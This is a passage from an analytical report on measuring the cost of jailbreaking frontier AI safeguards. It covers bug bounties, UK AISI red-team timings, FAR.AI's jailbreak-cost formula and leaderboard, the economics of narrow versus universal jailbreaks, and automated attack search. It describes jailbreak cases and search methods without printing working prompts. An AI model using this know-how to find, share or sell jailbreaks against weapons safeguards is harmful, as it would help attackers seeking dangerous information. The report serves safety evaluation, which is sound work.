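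Success also becomes more likely as people learn. If the four winners of the public challenge had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would have been (2/7)<sup>4</sup>, or less than 1%. The prize money probably drew more effort after the third day, but it is just as plausible that the winners needed several days to work out what the classifiers missed. If one person usually needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak, 170 people who each give up after ten hours add 1,700 hours to the total without getting close.

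Attack methods also improve, and a bounty tests a system only against the methods of its time. The experts who beat the two-stage system used automated tools, which get better as the models behind them do. Safeguards change too. Anthropic found during development that bugs in the software around a classifier can work as jailbreaks even when the classifier makes no mistake, so a clean result for one version may not hold after an engineer changes the software that connects the classifier to the model.

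Finally, the hours are estimates. Red-teamers reported only the time that each successful attack took. Anthropic estimated the 1,736 hours from its server logs, which it divided into five-minute blocks. This method leaves out time spent thinking about an attack offline, and it can include time when a script ran unattended. The campaign averaged one attempt every 32 seconds, which suggests that scripts made many of the attempts.

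A bug bounty in which nobody breaks the safeguard shows that most people who try for a few days will fail, which is useful to know if the safeguard is meant to stop novices. It is much weaker evidence that a few specialists with good tools would fail.

### Prizes and the cost of an attack

An unclaimed $25,000 prize doesn't show that a universal jailbreak costs more than $25,000 to make, because a red-teamer deciding whether to take part has to multiply the prize by the chance of winning it. Someone who puts that chance at one in ten can expect $2,500 on average, which pays for 25 hours of work at $100 an hour. When only the first entrant to succeed gets the money, as in OpenAI's programmes of 2025, each good competitor lowers that chance.

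Many people also work for less than their time is worth. Anthropic paid $55,000 for the public challenge, about $15 for each hour spent by the 339 more successful participants, and nobody had offered any money for the first two days. Some participants presumably took part for fun or reputation. A jailbreak from a hobbyist can therefore cost far less than a criminal would have to pay a specialist for the same hours.

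The rules make winning a prize harder than carrying out a real attack. An attacker can use a different prompt for each question, start again when a conversation goes wrong, and settle for answers to the few questions that matter. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for answering all ten of its questions with a single prompt but $10,000 for doing so with several, although the two results would be worth nearly the same to an attacker with ten questions.

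Other features make a bounty easier than a real attack. In the public challenge, participants learned from the grader at once whether an answer was good enough, while someone building a weapon learns this only by following the instructions and seeing whether they work. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone faced the same target. In normal operation, it could have studied the first successful attacks and retrained the classifiers against them.

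Testers can also fail as often as they like. Anthropic's table counts attempts only from users whose prompts the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who were using the free access for something else. The finished system refuses 0.05% of ordinary queries, so the testers in the table had at least 100 times the refusal rate of normal traffic. Anthropic has said that a record like this could lead it to investigate a user. A real attacker may therefore need new accounts repeatedly, and no bounty includes the cost of those accounts.

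These errors run in opposite directions and nobody has measured their sizes, so a prize can't be converted into the amount an attacker must spend. The bounties were designed to bring in universal jailbreaks, not to measure this amount, so Anthropic raised the reward for universal attacks and cut it for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also added 5% for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail that an unguarded model would give.

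This is a sensible way to spend a bounty budget if universal jailbreaks are the main danger. But it gives red-teamers little reason to report narrow jailbreaks, and the published results leave most of them out. An attack that gets answers to five of the eight questions does not appear in the table. The table therefore doesn't show whether the finished system was vulnerable to hundreds of narrow jailbreaks or hardly any, which matters because an attacker who combines narrow jailbreaks needs many of them.

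In the public challenge, one person found a universal jailbreak, while 339 people got at least one answer about chemical weapons that the grader accepted. The comparison is rough because the challenge tested an early version of the classifiers and the first question may have been the easiest, since the number of people who passed fell to four by the last one. But it shows how much a company leaves out when it reports only universal jailbreaks.

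Some people who find a jailbreak never submit it to a bounty because it is worth more to them elsewhere. In *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, Mascellino (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Someone selling such a tool earns money for as long as the jailbreak works, and reporting it would end the business. The weapons and biology bounties would not have paid for this jailbreak anyway, because their questions do not cover hacking.

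Ordinary software flaws have had an established market for years. Companies try to compete with the other buyers, who include governments and criminals, and a company that offers too little loses reports to them. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, puts OpenAI's top reward for exceptional critical flaws at nearly $172,000, more than three times the $50,000 it pays for a universal biology jailbreak. Competition from other buyers may explain the gap, which need not mean that the jailbreak is easier to find or does less harm. If a comparable market for jailbreaks grows, $50,000 may look low.

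### Disputes outside the paid programmes

People who find a jailbreak outside a bounty have not signed a confidentiality agreement, so they can announce it however they like. The public therefore hears about more attacks, but usually without the questions, grading or logs needed to judge how serious they are.

Anthropic disputed one such report in June 2026, after a researcher shared examples of what Claude Fable 5 would supposedly produce. According to Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic had also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had got "genuinely dangerous content" past its safeguards.

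The reply may be correct, but it uses a different standard from Anthropic's bounties. A bounty entry succeeds if it has half the relevant detail of an unguarded model's answer, even if the same facts are publicly available. In June the company asked instead whether the answers would give a wrongdoer any meaningful help beyond public sources. This is arguably the better question, but an answer could succeed in the bounty without giving such help. The review of recent use is also limited, because a jailbreak that hides its content from the classifiers may also hide it from the software that searches the conversations afterwards.

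In July 2026 the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced a universal jailbreak and withheld the method. Withholding it keeps the method from people who would misuse it, and the developer doesn't have to race copycats to a fix. But outsiders can't check how many questions the jailbreak gets a model to answer or how good the answers are, so they can't tell whether it is universal. A developer that never receives the method also can't train its classifiers on it. Such an announcement is a good reason for a company to look for the jailbreak, and Pliny's record of earlier jailbreaks makes this one hard to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than a bounty entry that someone else has reproduced and graded.

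The complaint of December 2026 concerns a jailbreak called Inception. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, published a note on it in April 2025. The jailbreak worked with almost the same wording on ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek. This breadth across products differs from the breadth the bounties test for, which is the number of questions a method works on.

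According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, a researcher who had worked with the centre's staff described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic had marked both as "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market listing, the researcher retried the Inception jailbreak and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher also complained that Anthropic does not answer emails about such issues. These claims are the researcher's own, reported second-hand.

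How serious the lapse is depends on what Claude disclosed. The seven methods had drawn information on incendiary weapons, illegal drugs and uranium enrichment from various models. A drug recipe would show a weakness in the model's own refusals but not in the classifiers, which Anthropic built to block weapons information. Detailed help with enrichment would be more serious, because it would mean that a method known for more than a year and a half had got past safeguards that Anthropic spent thousands of hours testing.

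If the account is accurate, the most likely explanation is that companies replace their models every few months, and a fix for one model may not carry over to the next. Software companies guard against this with regression tests, which repeat every old attack on each new version. OpenAI reports doing this for GPT-6 Astra, using jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Such a test takes little work because the prompts already exist, and it would have caught Inception if it had included the original report.

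## How much does it cost to break a safeguard?

Two organisations outside the AI companies have tried to measure directly how much time or money an attack takes, which can't be worked out from a bounty prize. UK AISI times its own experts while they attack a model. FAR.AI adds up the cost of running its software until it finds a universal jailbreak. Both measure what it takes to find the jailbreak. Once it is found, each further answer takes almost no time or money.

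### Hours of expert work

In December 2025, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert red-teamer needed ten minutes to get past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The newer model took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. At $100 an hour, the cost of a universal jailbreak rose from about $17 to $700.

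The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described this as an improvement "between model generations", but the evidence covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The ten-minute jailbreak was also that quick because somebody else had already discovered the weakness. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker would need only minutes too, until the company fixed the weakness. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore comes from comparing a model with a known, unrepaired weakness to a model without one.

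Progress looks much less even across the whole market. Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, said that some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The time can vary even more within a single model. One took five hours to break with requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. UK AISI explains that companies build some safeguards, such as extra classifiers, for only one subject, and that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend. It found the least progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because users can switch off the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies it no longer controls.

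More capable models are not much harder to break. In data from a public red-teaming contest, a model's score on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. UK AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. If so, jailbreaking can quickly become harder when a company decides to put more effort into defences, but it won't become harder just because models improve.

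Safeguards against hacking requests seem to have improved by 2026. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* identifies the model as GPT-5.5 and adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks the model carried out. Six hours is far longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for subjects outside biology, although he was describing a different model and did not say whether those subjects included hacking. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

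According to Penligent, UK AISI still developed some of its universal hacking jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, within hours. The testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they knew or could see more of the system than an ordinary customer, so an equally skilled outsider would probably have needed longer.

Davies calls expert time "a pretty rough metric". His team had spent two years developing its methods, and the hours for a single model exclude that preparation. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours. The times are most useful for comparing models that the same team attacked in the same period, and least useful for predicting how long a particular attacker would take.

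### How FAR.AI put a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard uses a test that anyone with the same software could repeat, instead of counting one team's hours. Timm and colleagues built 1,500 attacks from their collection of 67 techniques. Software chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They tried every attack on four models in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

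Half of the 72 requests in each domain ask for technical information that is dangerous in itself, and the other half are simpler and make the harmful purpose obvious. Trying every attack on every model with every request would have taken more than two million attempts, so the testers worked in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept it only if it worked on at least four. The remaining attacks then had to work on at least 12 of 24 other requests. The testers tried those that passed on all 72 requests, where the threshold was 75%, or 54 requests.

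The first stage saves a lot of testing and rejects few strong attacks. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of the eight, while one that works on 20% has only about a 6% chance.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average spending per universal jailbreak found (random search) | Estimated cost of finding the first one, by domain |
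|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 (biology: more than $14,200) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 (biology: more than $14,200) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | more than $14,200 |

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing the total it spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It must have spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* overstates the $58 result by describing an attack that drew harmful information "across every domain we tested". FAR.AI counted any attack that was universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology in Grok 4.5.

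A simple average also has little to do with a real attacker, who needs one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore added a second estimate in an appendix, based on an imaginary attacker who is careful with money. This attacker takes the candidate attacks one at a time in random order and tries each on eight requests. Any that works on fewer than half goes in the bin. The attacker tests the rest on up to 103 requests and stops at the first that proves universal. With slightly simplified notation, the expected cost is

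cost = *c* × [8 + *s*(103 − 8)] × *N*/*W* × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt. The bracket is the average number of attempts per candidate, since every candidate gets eight and the share *s* that passes the first check gets another 95. *N* is the number of candidates and *W* is the sum of their chances of passing both checks, so *N*/*W* is the average number of candidates the attacker tries before one succeeds. *R* corrects for working jailbreaks that resemble each other.

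As a made-up example, suppose an attempt costs five cents, one candidate in ten passes the first check, one in fifty is universal, and *R* is 1. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per candidate and needs 50 candidates, for a total of 875 attempts and about $44. An attacker who skipped the first check and gave every candidate the full test would make 5,150 attempts and pay about $258. FAR.AI estimates a similar gap. Without the first check, the cost for the four domains where it found universal jailbreaks rises to $719–$954 for Grok 4.5 and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

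The full test takes 103 requests because a jailbreak can do well on a small sample by luck. With 103, an attack that truly works on 75% of requests has at most a 5% chance of being mistaken for a better one, while an attack that works on 85% has at least an 80% chance of passing. Much of the estimated cost therefore comes from confirming that a jailbreak works. Oddly, the estimate falls when FAR.AI requires a universal jailbreak to work on a larger share of requests. By the same sample-size rule, a 60% threshold needs about 140 requests and a 90% threshold only about 25, and this saving outweighs the effect of fewer attacks qualifying. An attacker willing to try a promising jailbreak without confirming it first would spend less than the formula suggests.

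The correction *R* is more debatable. FAR.AI measures how many techniques each pair of working jailbreaks has in common. If ten equally good jailbreaks all differ completely, *R* is 1, but if every pair overlaps by half, *R* is 5.5 and the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high. Timm and colleagues correctly reason that ten versions of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. But an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own collection would find a working attack just as quickly in either case, because the speed depends only on the share of attacks that work. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection, which might lack the one technique that all the successes depend on.

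The two estimates can differ on which domain is a model's weakest. Hacking was Grok 4.5's cheapest domain by average spending, at $24 per jailbreak, but it was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed by the formula, at $206. A likely reason is that many of the hacking jailbreaks were variations on each other, although FAR.AI does not give the correction for each domain.

The models' ranking by cost is much more reliable than the dollar amounts. Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs with different settings for the first check. The typical cost ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting, and the other two models stayed above $12,000.

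### What an expert adds

The counts in the table understate the benefit of expertise, because the expert made only half as many attacks as the random search. The share of attacks on Grok 4.5 that were universal in at least one domain was 6.3% for the random search and 77% for the expert. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. So an attacker with the expert's list would expect to find a universal jailbreak for either model within the first two or three candidates, and would spend most of the money checking it.

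The expert red-teamer's attacks did best in almost exactly the same domains as random attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. The expert did not find new kinds of weakness, but reused a few effective techniques and left out those that rarely help. The expert's jailbreaks also worked in three or more domains more often than random ones did, even though the expert had not tailored them to any particular model or domain.

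A list of which techniques to combine would give a beginner much of the expert's advantage, so the gap between random and expert search may not last once such lists circulate. But for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the expert's experience made no measurable difference, because none of those 500 attacks was universal either.

### Why "none found" gives only a minimum

When no attack succeeds, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. To avoid claiming this, FAR.AI uses the same statistics as for a bounty in which nobody succeeds, replacing *W* with 3, the highest average number of successes consistent with seeing none. This gives 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, costs more than $14,200.

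FAR.AI gives that figure for all 12 combinations of model and domain in which it found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figure is the limit of what the test could detect, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. For the same reason, FAR.AI's "more than a hundredfold" range in cost is a minimum.

The minimum also allows for many jailbreaks. Three successes in 1,000 random attacks would be a rate of 0.3%. A rate just below that would still leave close to 300,000 universal jailbreaks among the more than 100 million variants in FAR.AI's collection. The test makes it unlikely that someone will find one by chance with little effort, but it can't rule out that they exist or that a better search would find them.

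The $14,200 is a minimum for someone who recombines known techniques at random, and people who adapt their attacks can pay much less. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, but UK AISI's experts had earlier developed one for hacking in six hours. At $100 an hour, that is $600, about 4% of $14,200. OpenAI changed its safeguards between the two tests, which may explain part of the difference. But GPT-5.5's successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also passed FAR.AI's test in July, and somebody reported a universal hacking jailbreak for it within weeks.

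Some of the biology scores may also overstate how well the models resist jailbreaks. FAR.AI used AI models to grade the answers, and they missed a third of the biology answers that human graders judged to be successful jailbreaks, compared with 11% for hacking. The AI graders must have missed a smaller share for the most effective attacks, because the expert's list produced ten universal biology jailbreaks in the older Grok 4.3. If they had missed a third of every attack's successes, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would have scored only 48 on average, below the 54 needed to count as universal. The stronger models' scores are less of a concern, because people checked 100 answers each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found no successful jailbreak that the AI graders had missed.

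Two models with the same score can also have different defences. When FAR.AI sent its requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's outer safeguards blocked all of them before the model began to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's outer safeguards blocked most requests about biology and hacking but less than 3% of those about chemical weapons, which the model itself had to refuse. Both approaches worked in this test. Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers, because an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. On chemistry, GPT-5.6 Sol seems to rely more on a single layer.

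A new version isn't always harder to break. None of the ten biology jailbreaks found with the expert's list in Grok 4.3 remained in Grok 4.5, but the other four domains had about as many jailbreaks as before or more. xAI had evidently strengthened the biology safeguards and left the rest much as they were. UK AISI found the same unevenness in 2025.

### What the dollar figures leave out

The leaderboard costs are what FAR.AI paid for access to the models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, based on an interview with FAR.AI's head, Gleave, describes them as API credits, the fees a company charges software developers for using its model. They exclude wages, which would matter more than the fees for the weaker models. If an attacker paid someone $100 an hour for three hours to set up the software, a $102 jailbreak would cost about $400.

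The attacker would also need the software. According to FAR.AI's announcement, a simple web search turns up the building blocks of some attacks in about fifteen minutes. Combining them and automatically grading thousands of answers takes more work. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open-weight model to write the lists of harmful details that its graders look for. Timm and colleagues therefore present their figures as prices for someone who already has their tools, and as a relative measure of difficulty for everyone else.

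The formula also leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts. The attacker in the invented example sends 875 openly harmful prompts before finding a jailbreak. If the company closed each account after 50 such prompts, the attacker would need 18 accounts, and each could cost more than all the prompts sent from it. The formula would give the same price whether the company watched its users closely or not at all.

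FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were correct, so a confident answer with a wrong temperature or quantity could pass its graders. A weapon-maker would use up materials and time finding such an error, while a hacker can just run the code. Jailbroken frontier models keep most of their ability, so these errors may be rare, but the attacker still has to spend resources checking for them.

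These omissions make the leaderboard's prices too low, but leaving out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers, makes them too high. Gleave acknowledges that the test is not the hardest possible one. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because each needs its own search against the live model, and repeating that for thousands of combinations would have been too expensive. They add that such attacks work particularly well on the most robust models. The errors therefore affect the two pairs of models differently. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were so easy to break that an attacker has little reason to pay for anything more sophisticated, and the true cost is probably somewhat higher than FAR.AI's estimate. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, an adaptive attack is the obvious choice, and the $14,200 estimate is a poor guide to what it would cost.

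### Time to the first jailbreak

Many tests report only how often attacks succeed. One is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming contests. It gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, it put this chance at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons.

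An attacker who fails can try again, so even these low success rates can lead to a successful attack. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone attacking Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once after 12 attempts, and someone attacking GPT-6.2 Astra would after 50. Real attempts are not independent, because a request that has failed ten times is probably one of the harder ones. The success rate alone doesn't show how much this matters.

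Suppose one model answers any harmful request on 5% of attempts. A second model answers half of the requests on 10% of attempts and never answers the other half. Both have an average success rate of 5%. After 50 attempts at each request, an attacker has answers to 92% of the requests from the first model and only about half from the second. An attacker whose project needs all the answers can finish it with the first model but not with the second.

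A more informative measure is budgeted time to first jailbreak. The tester sets a budget in advance, such as 40 hours or $1,000 per request, and records when the first usable answer arrives. If none arrives within 40 hours, the result is "more than 40 hours". Repeating this for many requests and several attackers gives a curve of how many requests have received a usable answer after each hour of work. The safety case described in the first section similarly records a red team's cumulative hours for a whole list of requests.

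The tester also has to include failed attempts in the data. The 27 hours reported by the people who broke Anthropic's first-generation classifiers, for example, leaves out everyone who tried and failed.

The budget also needs a unit. An attacker can send one prompt or hold a conversation of 50 messages, and each counts as a single attempt in a success rate. Measuring the budget in hours or dollars makes them comparable. Dollars are better when software carries out most of the attack, and hours are better when people who know what to try are scarce.

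UK AISI's times and FAR.AI's formula are both versions of this measure for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI has broken every system it tested, so it has had no failures to report. FAR.AI reports a failed attempt as a cost of "more than $14,200". Neither organisation publishes the cost of the first narrow jailbreak, which matters more to someone with only a few questions. FAR.AI's data contain one hint that this cost can be close to zero. When the testers put each technical request to Grok 4.5 ten times with no jailbreak, the model gave a usable harmful answer at least once for 15 of the 180 requests. Fable 5 did so for none, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for one each.

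### When software does the searching

Expert hours are a good measure of attacker cost only while experts search for jailbreaks themselves. On 17 February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. The New York Times later watched the institute's red team use its own software to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until the chatbot gave instructions for a biological weapon.

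A result such as "six hours" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of the work software did. If a person spent all six hours thinking, an attacker needs someone with similar skill. But if the person spent one hour setting up a program that ran for five, anyone who obtains a copy of the program can get the same result with much less skill.

Automation also lets an attacker finish sooner. One person can run twenty copies of a program overnight instead of paying twenty people to search for an hour each. The number of prompts and the fees stay about the same, but the search takes less calendar time. A safeguard that relied on the attacker losing patience after three weeks could therefore fail even though the attack still needed as many prompts.

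Some attackers may still be unable to run the search, because somebody has to write the program, and UK AISI's team had years of experience. Timm and colleagues also describe adaptive searches as substantially more expensive than the fixed attacks in their test, though affordable for a handful of requests. A program that sends thousands of harmful prompts is also far easier to detect than a person who tries 50, so the attacker may spend less on wages but more on new accounts. Automation makes a safeguard less useful if it depends on skill being rare, but it gives a company that watches for repeated refusals more evidence of misuse.

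Companies can also automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI says it will keep running automated red-teaming on GPT-5.6 after release, and that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again. It had already used 700,000 hours of computing on the search, which would cost $700,000 at an assumed rental price of $1 an hour for each chip. That is far more than UK AISI's experts cost. The comparison is partly unfair to OpenAI, because a defender has to look for every weakness while an attacker needs only one. But the search missed the jailbreaks that UK AISI found, so its cost doesn't indicate how much an attacker must spend.

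An estimate of human effort therefore needs a date and a description of the tools used, as a bounty result does. A company that cites UK AISI's 2025 figure of seven hours to argue that its model is safe would have to repeat the test whenever better attack software appears.

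## Which attackers does a higher cost stop?

In 2025, hiring an expert for the seven hours UK AISI needed to break a leading model's biology safeguards would have cost about $700. That price might make a student hesitate, but it would be trivial for a government laboratory. Whether a safeguard is expensive enough to break therefore depends on the attacker, and attackers differ in more than their budgets.

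| | Low-resource attacker | High-resource attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Less than $30,000 | Millions of dollars |
| Time | Weeks or months of one person's work | Months or years, with staff working in parallel |
| Subject expertise | At most a first degree in science or engineering | Specialists, such as recent PhDs from leading universities |
| Jailbreaking skill | Copies or buys methods that others found | Hires people who can find new ones |
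| Accounts | A few, often in the attacker's own name | Many, including stolen or fraudulent ones |

The $30,000 limit comes from Clymer and colleagues' definition of a novice. The millions of dollars and the PhDs come from the description of a "well-resourced team" in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The other entries are rough descriptions.

Many attackers fit neither column. A virologist working alone has the expertise but no staff. A skilled jailbreaker who knows no biology is still a novice by Clymer and colleagues' definition, which concerns experience with the weapon, not with AI. Much real misuse doesn't involve weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers scams, surveillance and influence operations as well as hacking and biology.

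### Whom the companies promise to stop

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic considers attackers, whether individuals or groups, with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. It says it will keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. It also expects, without guaranteeing it, to be able to show that its models don't make individuals and fairly small teams much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

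The policy is much weaker on well-resourced teams, which Anthropic worries could use AI to develop new weapons at least as deadly as COVID-19. It recommends safeguards that even well-staffed attackers could not reliably jailbreak, but Anthropic itself plans only to extend its existing kind of protection to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. UK AISI's experts have broken every system they tested, so probably no company can currently meet the recommended standard.

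Anthropic cites its competitors to explain the gap between its plan and its recommendation. Its previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now argues that the world may end up less safe if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, so it "cannot commit" to the stricter standard on its own.

OpenAI's promise also concerns people with little expertise. A model reaches its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as quoted by AI Lab Watch, if it gives meaningful help in creating known threats to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the basis of its approach.

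Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the help a model gives to "low to medium resourced actors". That is a slightly wider group, although Google doesn't say how much money such actors have. Its hacking threshold doesn't specify an attacker. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Google DeepMind's Helen King said in July that the company had not yet reached a critical threshold and would not launch a model that had reached one unless it had suitable safeguards.

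None of these companies promises to keep a determined state from getting help with a weapon. That is realistic, but a company can therefore keep its promise while a well-funded group uses its model to get such help.

### The cheaper of two routes

A low-resource attacker can get the answers in two ways, and a simple model shows how the prices interact. Suppose the attacker needs *n* answers. Finding a narrow jailbreak takes *s* hours and yields one answer. Finding a universal jailbreak takes *F* hours and yields all of them. An attacker who picks the cheaper route pays

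cost = min(*F*, *n* × *s*)

All the numbers in the following table are invented. The attacker needs 40 answers, and a universal jailbreak takes 300 hours to find.

| Situation | Cost of the narrow route | Cost of the universal route | What each attacker pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker, *s* = 2 hours | 80 hours | 300 hours | 80 hours |
| Ten attackers share a universal jailbreak, *s* = 2 hours | 80 hours | 30 hours each | 30 hours |
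| Lone attacker, *s* = 10 hours | 400 hours | 300 hours | 300 hours |
| Ten attackers share a universal jailbreak, *s* = 10 hours | 400 hours | 30 hours each | 30 hours |

If the company doubles *F* to 600 hours, the lone attacker with two-hour narrow jailbreaks still needs 80 hours. The money would be better spent on making narrow jailbreaks harder to find, but only until they take 7.5 hours each. At that point 40 of them take 300 hours, the same as the original *F*, and the attacker switches to a universal jailbreak. Making narrow jailbreaks harder to find doesn't slow the ten attackers who share. The company would have to raise *F* above 800 hours before the universal route took each of them more than 80.

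This is why a company needs to pursue both the blocking goal and the cost goal. If it blocks universal jailbreaks but neglects narrow ones, an attacker's cost is *n* × *s*, which can be very low. If it raises the cost of narrow jailbreaks but lets a universal one get out, each attacker bears only a share of *F*, and that share falls towards zero as more people use the jailbreak.

Whether a universal jailbreak is worthwhile for a lone attacker also depends on how many answers they need. It is worthwhile only above 150 answers if each narrow jailbreak takes two hours, or above 30 if each takes ten.

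Bug bounties make jailbreaks harder to sell than the model suggests. Suppose a specialist spends the 300 hours at $100 an hour and recovers the $30,000 by selling the jailbreak to ten buyers for $3,000 each. Any one of them could hand it to Anthropic, which in May 2025 was paying up to $26,000 for a universal weapons jailbreak. The seller would have to trust all ten buyers to turn down a large profit. Anthropic makes a similar argument that black-market sales are unlikely, and adds that the buyer runs an extra risk of being caught. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary company also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. But a bounty can't deter someone who posts a jailbreak for free.

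Another assumption in the model is that a universal jailbreak answers every further question with no extra work. This was not the case in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025. The four people who cleared all eight questions spent at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Even after seven answers, each of them needed at least three more hours for the last one. If every answer takes three hours even with a universal jailbreak, 40 answers take 120 hours on top of the search. Each of the ten sharers then spends 150 hours instead of 30, and narrow jailbreaks that take two hours each are again the better choice. However, Anthropic judged only one of the four jailbreaks clearly universal, and automated attacks may need much less adjustment between questions.

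Repairs also increase the work needed to rely on universal jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues imagine a company that retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has found, and an attacker who can use no more than three answers a day. If the company noticed every universal jailbreak on its first day of use, each would yield only three answers. An attacker who needed 40 answers would then need 14 jailbreaks, or 4,200 hours of work at 300 hours each. Real repairs are slower. In 2025 Anthropic expected simple ones to take between one and ten days, and deeper ones weeks or months. In ten days the same attacker could get 30 answers from one jailbreak, and one who had saved up the questions could get all 40 on the first evening. Repairs also do little against someone who uses each narrow jailbreak only once.

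None of these prices is very high for a high-resource attacker. Raising *F* from 30 hours to 300 adds $27,000 at $100 an hour. That is nearly everything a novice has, so it can rule out the attack for them, but it is less than 3% of a million-dollar budget. A team can also divide the search among its members, so the delay may be a few days.

A wealthy attacker may not need a jailbreak. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the classifiers, and an attacker might pose as such a customer or steal one's access key. An attacker who stole a copy of the model could run it without Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic considers all of this unlikely because of its vetting and security. But the cost model should still include a third term, *G*, for the cost of getting around the safeguard. The attacker's cost is then the smallest of *F*, *n* × *s* and *G*.

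*G* can be small. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where hired workers give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside firms vetted them, but Anthropic conceded in its own report that many of these firms could not have screened out even someone with few resources who wanted to make a weapon. Such a person would have been paid for their time and would still have faced the model's own refusals, but not the classifiers that bounty hunters spent thousands of hours attacking.

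### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

Suppose a company knows that getting the answers takes 300 hours. It still doesn't know how many attacks that prevents. Clymer and colleagues try to work this out in their *Example Safety Case*. The safety case starts from a red team's record of how long evasion takes, which makes the attacker's project longer, as described in the first section. To turn the delay into an estimate of harm, they add three numbers that experts would have to supply. These are the number of attempts per year, *a*, the average damage done by a successful one, *D*, and the spread of time that attackers are willing to spend, *f*(*t*). The yearly risk is then

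*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

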